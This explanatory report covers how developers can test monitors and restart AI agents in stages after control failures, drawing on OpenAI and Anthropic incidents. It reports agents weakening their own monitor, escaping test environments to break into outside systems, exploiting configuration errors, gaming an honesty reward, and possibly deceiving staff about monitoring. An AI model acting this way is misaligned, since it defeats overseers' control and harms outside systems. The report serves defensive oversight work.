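The pass mark of 188 is meant to separate a good monitor from a mediocre one. A monitor that really catches 90% of such cases would pass only about 3% of the time, while one that catches 95% would pass about 80% of the time. With a shorter test of 29 cases and no misses allowed, the mediocre monitor would pass about 5% of the time, but the good one would fail more than three times in four. A team that expects a good monitor to fail will soon start explaining failures away.

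The time limit for the drill should depend on how much damage the developer can tolerate. The 40 agents in the earlier example together complete 2.4 irreversible actions a minute. If the developer can tolerate 24 such actions, staff have 10 minutes to stop every agent, including the time it takes someone to answer the alert.

"Bounded" is the weakest term in the table and the most tempting to interpret too loosely. Staff may never learn why an agent weakened its monitor, as OpenAI admitted in October. They can't resume just because the behaviour seems unlikely to happen again, but they can if the agent no longer has permission to change anything connected to monitoring, since that repair works whatever the reason was.

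OpenAI plans to specify who may approve a restoration. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to management, and a board committee oversees its safety work. An internal group like this could approve restorations, provided the team that wants its agents restored can't overrule it. An outside approver would be more independent but slower, and few outsiders would know the systems well enough to ask probing questions.

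### Restarting in stages

Even if all five conditions hold, the first agents to resume should be few and closely limited. The invoice company might restart in four stages:

1. Staff run the agents in a sealed copy with no network and ask them to break out.
2. Two agents return to real work, but can only read files.
3. Ten agents can make changes, and a person approves anything irreversible.
4. All 40 return, under the ordinary rules.

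Each stage should last for a set number of sessions rather than a set time, because a week without problems is weak evidence if few sessions ran. By the rule used earlier for random samples, if 300 sessions pass without a problem, staff can be 95% confident that problems occur in at most about 1% of sessions. At that rate, a next stage of 600 sessions could still contain about six problems, and one of 3,000 could contain about 30, so doubling the work at each stage is much safer than multiplying it by ten. The calculation assumes that staff would recognise a problem, so they should check the early sessions against records the agents can't write. It also assumes that agents behave the same way when they have more access. This is doubtful, so irreversible actions should require approval until the final stage.

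Staff should agree in advance on what will stop the restart, such as:

- an agent opens an outside connection that nobody approved
- somebody or something tries a credential that staff have revoked
- a seeded case that should page staff does not do so within 10 minutes
- agents use a service to exchange messages when it is meant for something else
- the computing bill shows more agents than the inventory

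Any of these triggers should halt the agents automatically and return the restart to the first stage. The team that wants to resume should not be able to waive a trigger, though it can argue afterwards that the trigger was badly chosen.

OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day, about three days before they broke into Hugging Face. A rule that automatically ended the tests after any unapproved outside connection would have stopped the tests before the break-in. This would have required a reliable record of connections made through the shared service, as well as those made directly by the agents' machines.

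### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed

After 19 July, OpenAI approved workloads one at a time. Each needed a restricted environment, limits on its network access, suitable instructions, monitoring and a review. OpenAI kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically clear even the less dangerous hacking tests. Anthropic paused a whole class of tests and resumed them after introducing a common set of protections. By 31 August, its hacking tests were running again, internally and at outside partners.

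Anthropic's common protections included the classifier that blocks escape attempts, stronger isolation for its riskiest tests, and a search of recent transcripts. The search found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test software to reach outside resources. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, though Anthropic judged that none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was still fixing these errors when it announced that the tests had resumed. Under the conditions above, staff would first have had to fix each error or show that the new protections made it harmless.

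Its rules for outside partners come closer to restart conditions that can be tested. Before a series of tests, the partner should have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. The partner also has to confirm before each evaluation that the environment has no unintended connection, and check that the task can be solved, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to succeed.

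The two approaches differ partly because the causes differed. Anthropic's incidents came from a connection left open at a partner, which one set of rules can address. OpenAI's agents had got through a service shared by many kinds of work and gained access to much of the surrounding system, so the safety of one workload was little evidence that the next was safe. Approving each workload separately is slower and puts more strain on reviewers, but it is still the better default after a monitor has been compromised, because every workload the monitor watched has its own unreviewed history.

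Anthropic had already used a stricter method in its training. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and readmitted each of these only after it was fixed and passed a new review. Reviewers still wrongly dismissed some warnings, so a restart review needs its own checks. For instance, someone could slip in a workload with a known fault to see whether reviewers reject it.

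### Whether to use the same model again

The strongest reason not to reuse a model is that it may do the same thing again. In Anthropic's simulation of a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. One good outcome is weak evidence for reusing a model. In one of the real incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

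Replacing the model may help no more than improving the monitor. In the same simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. Suppose a comparable situation arises once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. Over 100,000 tasks, the monitor would miss about eight harmful actions by the older model, or about three by a newer one. If the developer kept the older model but raised the monitor's catch rate to 97%, it would miss about 2.4. However, a developer whose monitor has just failed should be slow to rely on a better one, and the simulated rates may not carry over to real work.

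A successor can also share the fault because developers often train it in the same way. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than it had before that training. If a developer withdraws a model but trains the next one without repairing the environments, the new model may behave the same way and be more skilled at it.

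Withdrawing a model is expensive, and neither company did it consistently. OpenAI locked away its research model, which had few users, but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards, although it had also taken part in the July attack. Anthropic continued to let some partners use Mythos 5 without its safeguards against hacking, and was writing extra rules for those partners. These choices are defensible, since safeguards and isolation change what a model can do, but the models that stayed in use were also the ones that would have been more expensive to withdraw.

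When staff notice a fault early, they can take a middle course and resume from a recent checkpoint, which loses little training. In February, Anthropic saw that a model in training had begun to write notes to an imagined reviewer and to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the training environments, and continued from there. A developer that discovers a fault after release may have to go back months, and may not be able to tell when the fault began.

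Whether to use the model again should probably depend on what it did and what its next task would be. If an agent disabled an alert because its instructions were ambiguous, the developer can correct the instructions, remove the permission and use the same model again. If it knowingly deceived staff about its monitoring, the developer should keep it away from any task where the monitor is the main protection until tests in a sealed environment give some reason to trust it. In either case, the model should not return as a monitor while its judgement is in doubt, because its mistakes in that role would hide those of every other agent.
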